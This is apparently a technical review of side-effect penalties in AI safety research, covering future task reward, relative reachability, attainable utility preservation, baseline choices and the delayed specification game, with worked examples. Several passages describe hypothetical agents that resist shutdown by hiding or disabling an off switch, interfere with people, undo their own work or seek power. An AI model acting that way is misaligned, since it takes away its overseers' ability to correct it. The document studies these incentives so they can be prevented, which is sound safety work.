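Proposition 2 says that in a deterministic world no policy has a higher no-reward value than the baseline policy. The proof compares the two policies one step and one task at a time. Let *n* and *n′* again be the distances of the agent and the reference agent from the goal of task *i*, now measured at step *T*. The agent's value for the task can't exceed the reference agent's:

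$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')} \le \gamma^{n'}$$

An agent that follows the baseline policy is in *s′_T* itself, so it receives exactly the amount on the right. Weighting both sides by the task probabilities and adding up all steps, where step *T* counts for γ^*T*(1 − γ)β, gives

$$W_\pi(s_0) \le W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

The printed proof uses the factor 1 − γ at every step, although the reward has *D* = 1 in terminal states. This makes no difference if the task never ends, or ends at the same step under every policy, because the terms still match one by one, but it matters if the agent can choose when the task ends. An agent that finishes at step *n* collects the remaining weight of γ^*n* all at once, based on what is achievable at that moment. If the agent does nothing, the same weight is spread over all later steps, during which other people may use things up.

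For example, suppose that γ is 0.9 and β is 1, and that the average value of future tasks for the reference agent is 0.8 until a person eats the sandwich at step 3, and 0.4 from then on. An agent that does nothing receives 0.271 × 0.8 + 0.729 × 0.4, or about 0.51. If the agent can enter a terminal state at step 1 with all the reference agent's options intact, it receives 0.8. This is an interference incentive by the paper's definition, because the baseline policy isn't optimal even though the world is deterministic and the agent has no task reward.

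Hurrying to finish before the person eats is milder than taking the sandwich, but it can still do damage. If finishing at step 1 means breaking something that lowers the average to 0.6, the total is 0.62, which is better than doing nothing.

The agent has a reason to stall when options grow over time. Suppose a delivery at step 3 raises the average from 0.4 to 0.8. Finishing at step 3 instead of step 1 then raises the auxiliary reward by about 0.29β and reduces a task reward of 1 by 0.171, so the agent waits if β is above about 0.59. Relative reachability doesn't create this incentive, which arises here because γ^*n′* now depends on when the agent finishes.

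A designer could close the gap by keeping the simulated world running after the task ends, with the agent idle, and continuing to give the auxiliary reward at the rate of 1 − γ. The inequality would then hold at every step, as in the printed proof.

### When the agent also has a task

The definition covers only an agent without a task. Filan pointed out to Krakovna on AXRP that it identifies the best policy in that case but doesn't rank the others. That ranking matters once there is a task reward, because the agent will then choose one of the other policies. Krakovna agreed and called the definition "not the final answer".

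Suppose there are two bread rolls on a table, and by default a person will eat one. The agent's task uses up a roll, and the possible future tasks differ only in how many rolls they require to be left. If the agent does its task and the person eats, no rolls are left, while the reference agent still has one. If the agent does its task but stops the person from eating, one roll is left, the same as for the reference agent. The agent therefore gets more auxiliary reward by stopping the person, even though an agent without a task would have left the rolls and the person alone.

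This incentive disappears if the goal states also record whether the person has eaten. The reference agent's state is then "one roll left and the person fed", which the agent can't reach whether or not it stops the person. The protection depends on how finely the designer describes the world, and leaving out other people's interests can bring the incentive back.

### When chance plays a part

Proposition 2 applies only to deterministic worlds. To show what goes wrong in stochastic ones, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent whose baseline policy is to stand still in a room. A person walks in, and 10 percent of the time they knock over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90 percent.

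Algorithm 2 samples the reference agent's world separately from the real one, so the reference agent's vase is whole 90 percent of the time, whatever is about to happen in the real room. Suppose the tasks that need a whole vase are worth 1 in total if both agents can do them. The table gives the expected reward on these tasks for an agent whose vase is still whole afterwards. If the vase is broken, the reward is 0 in every case.

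| What the person would do by default | Reference world drawn separately | Reference world with the same chance events |
|---|---|---|
| Knock over the vase | 0.9 | 0 |
| Leave it standing | 0.9 | 1 |

If chance events are drawn separately for the agent's world and the reference agent's world, an agent that sees the person stumbling towards the vase gains 0.9 by getting in the way. If both worlds share the same chance events, it gains nothing by getting in the way, because the vase breaks in the reference agent's world. And if the person is not going to touch the vase, the agent still has its full incentive not to break it.

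Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the two worlds under the same random seed, the number from which a simulator generates all its chance events. The agent would have an incentive to interfere if the baseline policy were not optimal for a given seed.

Separate draws also cause a problem in the simulated future tasks. Suppose the best route from the baseline state to some goal takes one step and fails permanently half the time. An agent that follows the baseline is in the same state as the reference agent, but the program simulates their attempts independently, so both succeed only a quarter of the time. With γ = 0.9, the task has a value of 0.225. If the agent instead moves to a state from which the route never fails, the value doubles to 0.45. The agent therefore has a reason to leave the baseline just to make its own success more certain. If both attempts used the same draws,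 the value would be 0.45 in both states.

Outside a simulator, nobody can rerun the world with the same random outcomes. Krakovna told AXRP that her proposal was "not very satisfying" for this reason, and that she would like others to work on the problem.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises a concern about chaotic worlds, in which a small movement changes much of what follows. If an agent's walk across a room eventually alters the weather, the real world will differ from any single baseline world no matter how careful the agent is. A penalty on that difference would then discourage all action. The designer could lower the penalty's weight until the agent starts to move, but the penalty might then be too weak to prevent real harm.

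The proposal is to compare how likely each state is given the agent's actions with how likely it would be under the baseline policy. This averages over every chance event that the agent didn't cause. In the vase example, an agent that leaves the person alone has a 10 percent chance of ending up with a broken vase, the same as under the baseline, so it receives no penalty. If it always stops the person, the chance falls to 0 and the agent is penalized.

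But an agent could also stop the person every time and break the vase itself one time in ten. If the states recorded only the condition of the vase, the probabilities would match and the agent would receive no penalty. Comparing worlds under the same seed would reveal both the interference and the damage. Lindner and colleagues knew of no method that had implemented the comparison of probabilities.

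### What does it mean to do nothing?

Each of these methods needs a baseline policy, and Krakovna and colleagues assume that the designer already has one. In a gridworld this is easy, because the agent can choose to stay put. In their experiments, they estimated the baseline from what the agent had seen happen after it stayed put. For states where it had not yet tried this, they assumed that nothing would change.

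Many systems have no neutral "do nothing" action. A walking robot that sends no signal to its motors falls over, and a program that trades shares still owns whatever it last bought. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, avoid the need for such an action by comparing the world with one in which the AI was never turned on. They imagine that a signal must pass through a wire to start the AI. The baseline is a probability distribution over the ways the world might have gone if something had blocked that signal.

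An agent that was never deployed differs from one that is on but idle because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings. A robot standing still in a corridor blocks the way, and people may wait for the robot to start work. One problem with the blocked signal, which Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote, is that people whose machine doesn't start will probably just try to turn it on again. The blocked signal is also hard to express as a policy, and the reference agent needs a policy to follow.

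The choice of baseline matters most for systems that must act continuously. A reviewer of the 2020 paper asked how to pick a baseline for an autonomous car, since doing nothing seemed about the worst thing it could do. The 2018 paper had already described a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. With a baseline that restarts at each step, the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilt it anyway. Starting the baseline at the beginning of the task doesn't always help. Lindner and colleagues point out that the car is already moving if the agent takes over from a human driver on the highway.

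With the future task reward, such a baseline causes two problems. First, the reference agent is sitting in a wreck, so nearly every future task is worth 0 and the agent gets almost no credit for keeping the car and its passengers unharmed. Second, by Proposition 2, the baseline policy is optimal when there is no task reward. Here that policy is to crash, so only the task reward gives the agent a reason to stay on the road. If the baseline were a world in which nobody had deployed the agent, the human would still be driving and neither problem would arise.

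In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), Krakovna defended the baseline as a description of what happens by default, not of what should happen. It is meant to filter out events that the agent didn't cause. If nobody deploys the agent and a person dies, she argued, the death is not part of the agent's impact. This is a good answer for an agent that nobody turned on, but it is less convincing for one that is already driving, because the human has let go of the wheel expecting the agent to steer.

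One alternative is a baseline policy that acts sensibly. For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggested following the road, but found it hard to define such policies without referring to a particular task. Experts could write a safe policy for each kind of system, though Lindner and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible. They think researchers must solve this problem before anyone uses these penalties for continuous control. In a comment on Krakovna's post, Alexander Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, proposed training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens. However, the more a baseline policy does, the more damage the agent can do without penalty. If the default driver splashes pedestrians, for example, the agent has no reason to avoid splashing them too.

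Even a suitable baseline becomes less useful over time. The initial baseline compares the present with a world in which the agent has been idle since the task began. Once a household robot has worked for ten years, the family in that idle world would long ago have hired a cleaner or moved house. The program must also track how many steps have passed, which breaks the assumption in standard learning methods that the reward depends only on the agent's present state. To avoid this second problem, Vika suggests either drawing a single baseline state at random from a simulation of the idle world or applying one penalty at the start, based on simulations of the agent's policy and of idleness.

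Krakovna told AXRP that restarting the baseline whenever the agent completes part of its work could address the first difficulty, though she considered this ad hoc too. The more often the baseline restarts, the closer the method comes to comparing each action with doing nothing.

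## How does this differ from comparing each action with doing nothing?

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses a stepwise baseline, which compares the agent's position after each action with where the agent would be if it had done nothing at that step. The future task reward uses the initial baseline, which is the state the world would be in if the agent had been idle since the task began. With the initial baseline, an agent can gain by repairing damage it did ten steps ago, which the stepwise baseline would treat as part of the default.

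### The baseline and the deviation measure

In the 2019 revision of their paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues split side effect penalties into two parts that a designer can choose separately. At each step, the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the reward for the current task and β is a weight. The program compares the actual state with the baseline state, *s′*, and the deviation measure, *d*, turns the difference into a number.

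Besides the initial and stepwise baselines, a designer can use the starting state itself, as the reversibility reward does. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) links each baseline to an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The starting state is a good baseline if people have already arranged things as they want them. The initial baseline is good if processes already under way are producing what people want, and the stepwise baseline is good if people and processes keep adjusting to whatever the agent does. For example, if a robot parks in a corridor and people start walking around it, their new route becomes the default under the stepwise baseline.

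Most deviation measures in this literature have the same general form:

$$d(s;s') = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s') - V_x(s)\big)$$

Each *x* is something the agent might want to achieve, *V_x* is how well the agent could achieve *x* from a given state, and *w_x* is a weight. The function *f* determines which differences count. If *f*(*z*) = max(*z*, 0), only losses count, and if *f*(*z*) = |*z*|, gains count as well.

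Relative reachability takes every state as a possible goal, gives them all equal weight and counts only losses:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';y) - R(s;y),\,0\big)$$

Here |𝒮| is the number of states and *R* is reachability. Krakovna and colleagues use the example of a room with two vases, which has four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Suppose the discount factor for reachability is 0.9 and both vases are whole in the baseline state. If the agent breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the state with both whole (a loss of 1) or the state with only the second broken (a loss of 0.9). The penalty is 1.9/4, or 0.475. If it breaks both vases, it also can no longer reach the state with only the first broken, and the penalty rises to 2.8/4, or 0.7. A measure based only on whether the agent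 can return to the baseline state would give a penalty of 1 in both cases.

### The AUP formula and its scaling term

AUP replaces the goal states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on, which may be random. For each one, the program learns a Q-function. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, Turner and colleagues define the penalty as

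$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

The stepwise baseline is built into this formula, since both terms start from the same state *s*. The size of the penalty depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary, so the program divides it by the total value of the auxiliary goals after doing nothing:

$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

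If *P* is the penalty for an action and *C* is the scale in the present state, the agent's total reward for that action is

$$R - \lambda\,\frac{P}{C}$$

The weight λ plays the same role as β. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward *R* is wrong.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 5, 3 and 2 if the agent does nothing and 4, 3 and 4 if it takes some action. The penalty is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 and the scale is 10, so with λ = 0.67 the action lowers the agent's reward by about 0.2. If the designer multiplies all the auxiliary rewards by ten, the penalty becomes 30 and the scale 100, and the reduction stays the same.

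Adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards changes how much an action deducts from the agent's reward. With γ = 0.996, an extra reward of 1 per step adds 250 to the value of every goal. The penalty is still 3, but the scale is now 760 and the deduction is less than 0.003. Turner and colleagues avoid this in their tests by drawing each state's rewards from between 0 and 1. They also suggest dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead of by this scale. A constant would then cancel out, because both penalties are differences.

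AUP and the future task reward also treat the end of the task differently. In AUP, the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal once the episode is over, so all the values drop to 0. The penalty then equals the scale, and finishing a task worth 1 brings only 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. Under the future task reward, the next task starts when the current one ends, so an agent that finishes keeps the value of everything it can still do.

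### The vase on the conveyor belt

The stepwise baseline was a response to a fault in the initial baseline. Suppose a vase is on a conveyor belt and will fall off the end and break, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off the belt. The agent should lift the vase off and leave it there. But the vase is broken in the initial baseline's comparison world, so the agent may receive a penalty at every step while the real vase is whole. To avoid this, the agent can lift the vase off, collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. This is offsetting, which means undoing an effect of one's own earlier action to return to the baseline.

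Relative reachability penalizes the agent for a whole vase because of discounting, even though the agent can do more with a whole vase than with a broken one. Consider a simplified world with three states, in which the vase is off the belt, on the belt or broken. An agent that has saved the vase needs three steps to reach the broken state, one to put the vase back and two for the belt to carry it to the end. In the comparison world, the vase is already broken. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent therefore loses 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271, on the goal of reaching the broken state, and the average loss over the three goals is 0.09. The penalty is 0.09β at every step until the vase breaks.

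The future task reward creates the same incentive, because in deterministic worlds it depends on the smaller of the agent's value and the reference agent's value for each goal. The average in this example is 0.243 while the vase is whole and 0.333 once it is broken, again a difference of 0.09.

Without discounting, the difference disappears, because the agent can still break the vase with certainty at any time. But if the measure counts gains as well as losses, the agent is also penalized for the two extra states that the rescue keeps reachable. The penalty is then 0.72β with discounting and 0.67β without. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the relative reachability and AUP papers, describes the deviation measure as "a filter for the properties of the baseline". The baseline creates the incentive to offset, but the deviation measure can weaken or remove it.

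The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back. When the agent lifts the vase off the belt, it is penalized once, in the same step that it receives the reward. From the next step on, the default is that the vase stays where it is. Doing nothing then adds no penalty, and putting the vase back can only increase the total penalty.

The AUP formula has two other advantages over the initial baseline. If the agent does nothing, the program subtracts each value from itself, so the penalty is 0. Since the penalty is never negative, an agent without a task has no reason to interfere, even when outcomes are partly random. The penalty also depends only on the current state and action, so the program doesn't have to track how many steps have passed.

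### The vase dropped from a tower

Restarting the baseline at each step makes the program miss delayed effects. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase breaks a few seconds later, the program is comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at the last step. The vase would have broken in that case too, so the agent receives no penalty when it breaks.

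Measures based on reachability or attainable value partly account for delayed damage, because they depend on what the agent could still achieve. If nobody can catch the falling vase, every goal that needs it whole is lost as soon as the agent lets go, and the penalty comes at that moment. These measures miss the damage when the agent could still prevent it but has no reason to.

Suppose the agent takes a vase from a shelf and puts it on the conveyor belt, where it will break two steps later. One of the possible goals is to have the vase whole on the shelf. This goal is worth 1 before the action and 0.9 afterwards, because the agent could put the vase back in one step. The agent receives a penalty for the loss of 0.1. It then stands still while the vase travels along the belt and breaks, and receives no further penalty.

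Inaction rollouts partly repair this. From both the actual state and the baseline state, the program simulates what follows if the agent does nothing, and it compares the two sequences. Krakovna and colleagues replace each value with a discounted average over its rollout:

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_x\big(I^k(s)\big)$$

Here *I^k*(*s*) is the state after *k* steps of doing nothing from *s*. In a deterministic world, the program can compute a state's rollout value recursively, as (1 − γ) times the state's own value plus γ times the rollout value of the state one step of doing nothing later. The recursion printed in the paper also multiplies the second term by 1 − γ, which doesn't agree with the sum.

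In the example, the rollout from the shelf has a value of 1 at every step. The rollout from the belt has values of 0.9, 0.9 and then 0 forever, because the vase is broken. With γ = 0.9, its average is 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81), or 0.171. The loss is therefore 0.829 instead of 0.1, and the agent incurs it as soon as it puts the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues use a simpler version that compares the two rollouts at a single later step. Here, that loss would be only 0.1 after one step but 1 from the second step on, so the result depends on the length of the rollout.

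Rollouts require a model of what happens when the agent does nothing, including how other people react. Suppose an agent persuades a cleaner to throw a vase away. Unless a rollout accurately predicts this, the agent gets no penalty, because by the time the cleaner acts, the vase would be thrown away even if the agent did nothing. A comment on *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, a post about interference, warned that a penalty that ignores people's reactions gives the agent a reason to act through other people. According to the comment, the stepwise baseline has this fault but may avoid offsetting, while the initial baseline avoids this fault but may allow offsetting. The initial baseline penalizes the agent for the missing vase because it compares the outcome with a world where the agent never acted, and so never persuaded the cleaner.

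Restarting the comparison doesn't solve the problem of chaotic worlds either, since even a single action can change much of what follows. Lindner and colleagues consider this less serious if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have such effects, because the agent rarely needs those actions for its work.

### The open door

Even with a perfect model, inaction rollouts miss some delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues show this with an agent that has to go to the store. It starts in a house where a closed door protects a vase from the wind. The agent must open the door to leave, and the wind will knock the vase over unless the agent closes the door behind it.

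With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the program first compares opening the door with staying at home. The vase breaks if the agent opens the door and then does nothing, but not if it stays at home. The agent therefore receives the penalty for a broken vase when it opens the door, although the vase is still standing.

The agent is now outside and the door is open. If it walks on, the vase breaks, but the vase would also break if it did nothing, so the agent gets no further penalty. If it closes the door, the vase stays whole, but the penalty it has already received is not reduced. The total penalty is the same either way, and closing the door takes an extra step.

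The initial baseline compares every later state with a world in which the agent never left the house and the vase is intact. The vase matches that world only if the agent closes the door.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.81 if it goes straight to the store and 0.729 if it stops to close the door, and a penalty of 0.6 if a vase breaks. The table leaves out any smaller penalties.

| What the agent does | Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Initial baseline |
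|---|---|---|
| Leaves the door open | 0.81 − 0.6 = 0.21 | 0.81 − 0.6 = 0.21 |
| Closes the door | 0.729 − 0.6 = 0.129 | 0.729 |
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent leaves the door open. If the designer raises the penalty for a broken vase to 0.85, the agent stays at home, although it could make the trip without doing any harm. No penalty for a broken vase, however large, makes the agent close the door, because the rollout has the agent stand still after opening the door, whatever it plans to do.

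The table counts only losses. If the measure counts all change, as AUP's does, closing the door is even less attractive. The vase would break by default, so saving it counts as a change and adds another 0.6 to the agent's penalty.

The initial baseline misses damage that happens after the task ends. Suppose the agent leaves a bath running and finishes its task before the water reaches the rim. The future task reward assumes the agent will follow the best policy for each later task, and that policy can begin by turning off the tap. The agent therefore loses almost no reward, even if nobody gives it another task until the house is flooded.

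### When should an agent undo its own effects?

An agent that closes the door behind it and one that puts the rescued vase back on the belt are both offsetting, because each undoes something it did earlier and so brings the world closer to the initial baseline. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the effect is part of the task. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the store, so the agent should undo its effects. Saving the vase is the task itself, so the agent should not undo it. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting, while the initial baseline allows both.

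Krakovna and colleagues propose using the initial baseline and relying on the task reward to protect the purpose of the task. The designer gives a reward of 1 at every step while the vase is whole, instead of a single reward for lifting it off the belt. In the simplified world with three states, a whole vase then brings 1 − 0.09β per step and a broken one brings 0, so the agent keeps the vase whole as long as β is below about 11. If the measure counts all change, β has to stay below about 1.4. Krakovna and colleagues think it is fair to expect the designer to specify such a reward. A designer can't list everything the agent should avoid, but the task reward is supposed to describe what the agent should achieve.

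Lindner and colleagues explain that designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, but not the consequences that made it worth doing. For example, a designer may reward a robot for the flames being out after a kitchen fire. If the robot had done nothing, the house would have burnt down, so the standing house and every later meal in it are departures from the baseline. To prevent offsetting, the designer has to reward these consequences too. This is still a shorter list than every possible kind of damage, because it contains only what the task was for.

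Lindner and colleagues also raise three objections to the proposal:

- **Other damage.** A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may be high enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. An agent that earns 1 per step for a whole vase will accept almost that much damage per step to protect it, perhaps by locking everyone out of the room.
- **Tasks without an end state.** Some tasks bring rewards at many points along the way. If a robot earns a reward for each parcel it delivers, no single state means that the work is done.
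- **Shutdown.** An agent that continues to earn rewards after finishing has a new reason to avoid being switched off.

The third objection is the most serious because it means that fixing the fault in the penalty makes the agent harder to correct. A designer could reduce this problem by modeling the reward as continuing after shutdown for as long as the vase stays whole. But the agent would still resist a shutdown that left the vase unguarded. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the problem of offsetting is unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline that allows only desirable offsetting.

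### Why the recommendation changed

The two papers led by Krakovna recommend opposite baselines. In the 2019 revision of the relative reachability paper, the goal was a penalty that avoids interference and offsetting but still distinguishes large damage from small. The stepwise baseline met these conditions when combined with relative reachability or attainable utility, and inaction rollouts seemed to handle delayed effects. The initial baseline did equally well only with undiscounted relative reachability, which ignores any change the agent can reverse.

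The door example in the 2020 paper showed that rollouts don't give the agent a reason to offset the delayed effects of its own actions. Krakovna and colleagues shifted their priority to handling these effects and relied on the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting.

Which baseline is better depends on the task. When an agent fetches, cleans or delivers, most of the danger comes from the means it uses, and the initial baseline gives it a reason to reverse its side effects. Rescues and repairs are meant to change what would otherwise happen, so the initial baseline rewards the agent for undoing its own work. A designer can often recognise such tasks in advance and write their rewards with more care, but it is much harder to foresee every side effect an agent might leave behind, such as an open door. This favours the initial baseline for short tasks, provided that doing nothing is a sensible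 default, which it isn't for a moving car.

### Penalizing losses or all change

A separate question is whether the function *f* in the deviation measure should count gains as well as losses. Relative reachability counts only losses, which seems natural, because nobody minds if the agent becomes better at doing what its principal wants. AUP counts both, which Turner and colleagues justify with an argument about shutdown.

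Suppose the designers of a factory robot notice a mistake in its reward and are about to switch it off. If the robot does nothing, it will be off and unable to pursue any goal, whereas if it hides, it stays on and can pursue all of them. Hiding is an enormous gain compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone is 0, and the task reward gives the robot a reason to hide. A penalty on both gains and losses would be large for hiding. It would also discourage the robot from switching itself off when nobody has asked it to, because that would be an equally large loss.

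This protection depends on inaction rollouts. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Its single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on. Disabling the switch at the first step should bring a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with γ = 0.996. But the Q-function is calculated as if the agent will act as well as possible for the auxiliary goal from the next step on, which includes disabling the switch at the second step. The calculated difference is therefore only 1. A rollout that keeps the agent idle past the deadline restores most of the penalty.

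Turner argues in his thesis that most goals are easier to achieve with more power and resources, so capable agents will tend to seek both. Penalizing gains also works against this tendency, though he says he has no method that reliably prevents an agent from seeking power.

The disadvantage of penalizing all change is that the penalty also applies to improvements. Suppose a robot has to repair a broken lift. The repair makes every goal on the upper floors easier to achieve, but the penalty is the same as for breaking a working lift. If the designer reduces the penalty's weight until the repair is worthwhile, the robot will also break a lift whenever doing so brings as much reward. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* acknowledges that this kind of penalty can hinder desirable change more than a penalty on losses does. Lindner and colleagues go further and argue that a deviation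 measure needs some notion of whether an effect is good or bad, because the effect's size alone doesn't show this.

Penalizing all change also works badly with the initial baseline. The lift is still broken in the idle world, so the robot would be penalized at every step after repairing it, which gives it a strong reason to break the lift again. With the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for the repair only once.

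The future task reward, like relative reachability, doesn't count gains. If the reference agent has been shut down, it can't complete any future task, so every task is worth 0 to the real agent whether it accepts shutdown or hides. The future task reward then doesn't affect the decision, and hiding still earns more task reward. An agent with this reward may close the door behind it but avoid shutdown, while an AUP agent with long enough rollouts has a reason to accept shutdown but none to close the door.

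The table compares the baselines on the three problems.

| Baseline | Reason to interfere with others | Reason to offset its own effects | Delayed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | Yes if the task moves things, since the agent gains by carrying a delivered box back; no for the rescued vase, which was whole at the start | Count when they happen, if the task is still running |
| Initial baseline | Largely removed in worlds without chance | Yes, both when this is wanted (the door) and when it is not (the vase on the belt) | Count when they happen, if the task is still running |
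| Stepwise baseline without rollouts | No | No | Missed if the agent could still have prevented them |
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts | No | No, even when this is wanted | Count once, when the agent sets them in motion; preventing them afterwards earns nothing |

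## What should an agent do before it is told the true goal?

AUP grew out of the way Turner and colleagues described reward design in 2019, as a game with many rounds. The designers supply a reward function, and the agent computes and follows a policy for it. The designers then notice what went wrong and supply a corrected function, which the agent follows in turn. The agent aims for low regret, meaning that its reward over all the rounds should be as close as possible to what it could have earned under the correct function.

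The iterated game motivated AUP, but AUP was not derived from it. In 2022, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli simplified the game to a single correction and worked out what the agent should do before that correction.

### The delayed specification game

Their model is an assistance game, in which a person and an agent pursue the same reward function but only the person knows what it is. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), researchers first studied such games under the names "hidden-goal MDPs" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". The delayed specification game has two players, the principal and the agent, and the following rules:

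- Both players see the complete state of the world at every step.
- Only the principal sees the true reward function, *R*. The agent knows the probability distribution it comes from, 𝒟.
- At each step the principal either does nothing or reveals the whole function, which gives a number for every state. Neither choice changes the world.
- The revelation comes at a random time, *t*, which doesn't depend on anything the agent has done.
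- Until then, the agent has no way to learn more about *R*.

Turner and colleagues point out that people in some ordinary jobs have to act before they know their goal. An Uber driver without a passenger can wait near many likely customers. A cook in an empty restaurant doesn't know what the first customer will order, and so prepares for a range of dishes.

Once the principal reveals *R*, the agent should follow the best policy for it. The open question is how the agent should act before then. Turner and colleagues call the agent's rule for this period its prefix policy.

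### Reward now and options later

Theorem 2.7 splits the agent's expected reward at the moment of revelation. During the silence the agent can't adapt its behavior to the true function, so a state is worth the average reward that the candidate functions assign to it, written *R̄*(*s*). After the revelation the agent can adapt. From the state *s_t* that it has reached, it can expect the average of the candidates' optimal values, written *V̄*\*(*s_t*). Apart from a constant factor, the total is

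$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i\,\bar R(s_i)+\gamma^t\,\bar V^*(s_t)\right]$$

where the expectation covers both the time of revelation and the states the agent visits.

The first term averages the candidate functions before the agent optimizes, so one course of action has to serve them all. The second takes the average after the agent has chosen the best policy for each function separately. A state can therefore have a low mean reward and a high *V̄*\* if it suits none of the goals yet but the agent can quickly reach each of them from there.

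The paper states the theorem with a quantity called POWER, which is *V̄*\* without the reward of the present state, rescaled to an amount per step:

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(\bar V^*(s)-\bar R(s)\right)$$

If every state has the same mean reward, only POWER matters, and the agent should just keep its options open. Only the mean reward matters when every state has the same POWER. This is also true in the limit where the agent is never told the true goal, because it then has no use for its options.

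The best plan also depends on whether the agent knows when it will be told the goal. If it knew the principal would speak at step 10, it would need its options only at that step, so it could take the furniture apart at step 2 as long as it put everything back together in time. If it may be told at any moment, it has to account for the options it loses at every step while the furniture is in pieces.

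### A constant chance of hearing the goal

Theorem 2.9 covers the case in which the principal reveals the goal with the same probability, *p*, at each step. The average wait is then 1/*p* steps. The best prefix policy is the one that maximizes an ordinary reward,

$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\,\bar V^*(s)$$

with a discount factor of (1 − *p*)γ in place of γ.

The proof calculates how much each state counts. The agent is still waiting at the end of step *i* with probability (1 − *p*)^*i*, so the mean reward of state *s_i* has weight γ^*i*(1 − *p*)^*i*. The goal is revealed at exactly step *i* with probability *p*(1 − *p*)^(*i* − 1), so the later value of *s_i* has weight γ^*i* *p*(1 − *p*)^(*i* − 1). Multiplying both weights by 1 − *p* gives (1 − *p*)((1 − *p*)γ)^*i* and *p*((1 − *p*)γ)^*i*, and doesn't change how the policies rank.

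A decision problem with a hidden part is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and in general the agent has to plan for every belief it might come to hold. Solving a POMDP is PSPACE-hard, so nobody knows an efficient procedure for all cases. The delayed specification game is much easier to solve because the agent's belief about the goal stays at 𝒟 until it learns everything at once. Because *p* is constant, the expected wait after nine silent steps is the same as at the start, so the agent doesn't have to track how long it has waited. The game therefore reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process, for which efficient methods exist. The program still has to find *V̄*\*, which requires finding a best policy for every candidate function or for a sample of them.

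A constant *p* is also a reasonable default for a designer who can only guess the average wait, because it gives the distribution over whole numbers of steps that adds the fewest assumptions beyond that average.

### Stew or separate orders

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot cook is waiting for the first order of the day. It can put all its ingredients into a stew, which it can't undo. The stew brings a mean reward of 1 per step across the possible orders. The cook can't adapt the stew once it knows the order, so the mean reward stays at 1 per step, for a later value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the cook keeps its ingredients, the mean reward is only 0.5 per step while it waits, but it can then cook what the customer wants, for a later value of 14. The POWER is 1 for the stew and 1.5 for the ingredients.

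By Theorem 2.9, the stew scores (1 − *p*) + 10*p* per step and waiting scores 0.5(1 − *p*) + 14*p*. The scores are equal when 0.5(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, which gives *p* = 1/9, or an expected wait of nine steps.

| Chance of an order at each step | Expected wait | Score of the stew | Score of waiting | Total if the cook makes the stew | Total if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 steps | 1.45 | 1.175 | 9.5 | 7.79 |
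| 1/9 | 9 steps | 2 | 2 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 steps | 2.8 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 10.79 |

The last two columns give the expected discounted reward in the original game, starting with the ingredients still raw. They rank the two choices in the same order as the scores do. If orders are rare, a cook that waits gives up half its reward for a long time to keep options it seldom uses, so it should make the stew. If orders are frequent, it should wait.

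The tie also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and the same rewards per step, the later values are 100 and 140, and the cook should wait even if it expects the order to take 80 steps.

### The future task reward as an approximate case

If we apply Theorem 2.9 to equally likely goals that each give a reward of 1 in a single state, *V̄*\* becomes an average of how well the agent can reach each state. Turner and colleagues therefore describe the future task reward as approximately a special case. Both methods assume a constant chance at each step that something new begins, which in the 2020 paper is the probability 1 − γ that the current task ends.

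The two setups differ in several details. Under the uniform distribution, every state in the game has the same mean reward, so the agent has no current task, and Krakovna and colleagues add one separately. Their future tasks give reward once, when the agent reaches the goal state, whereas a reward function in the game gives it at every step the agent stays in the right state. They also use a single γ both to discount for delay and as the chance that the task continues, while the game uses a separate number for each and multiplies them.

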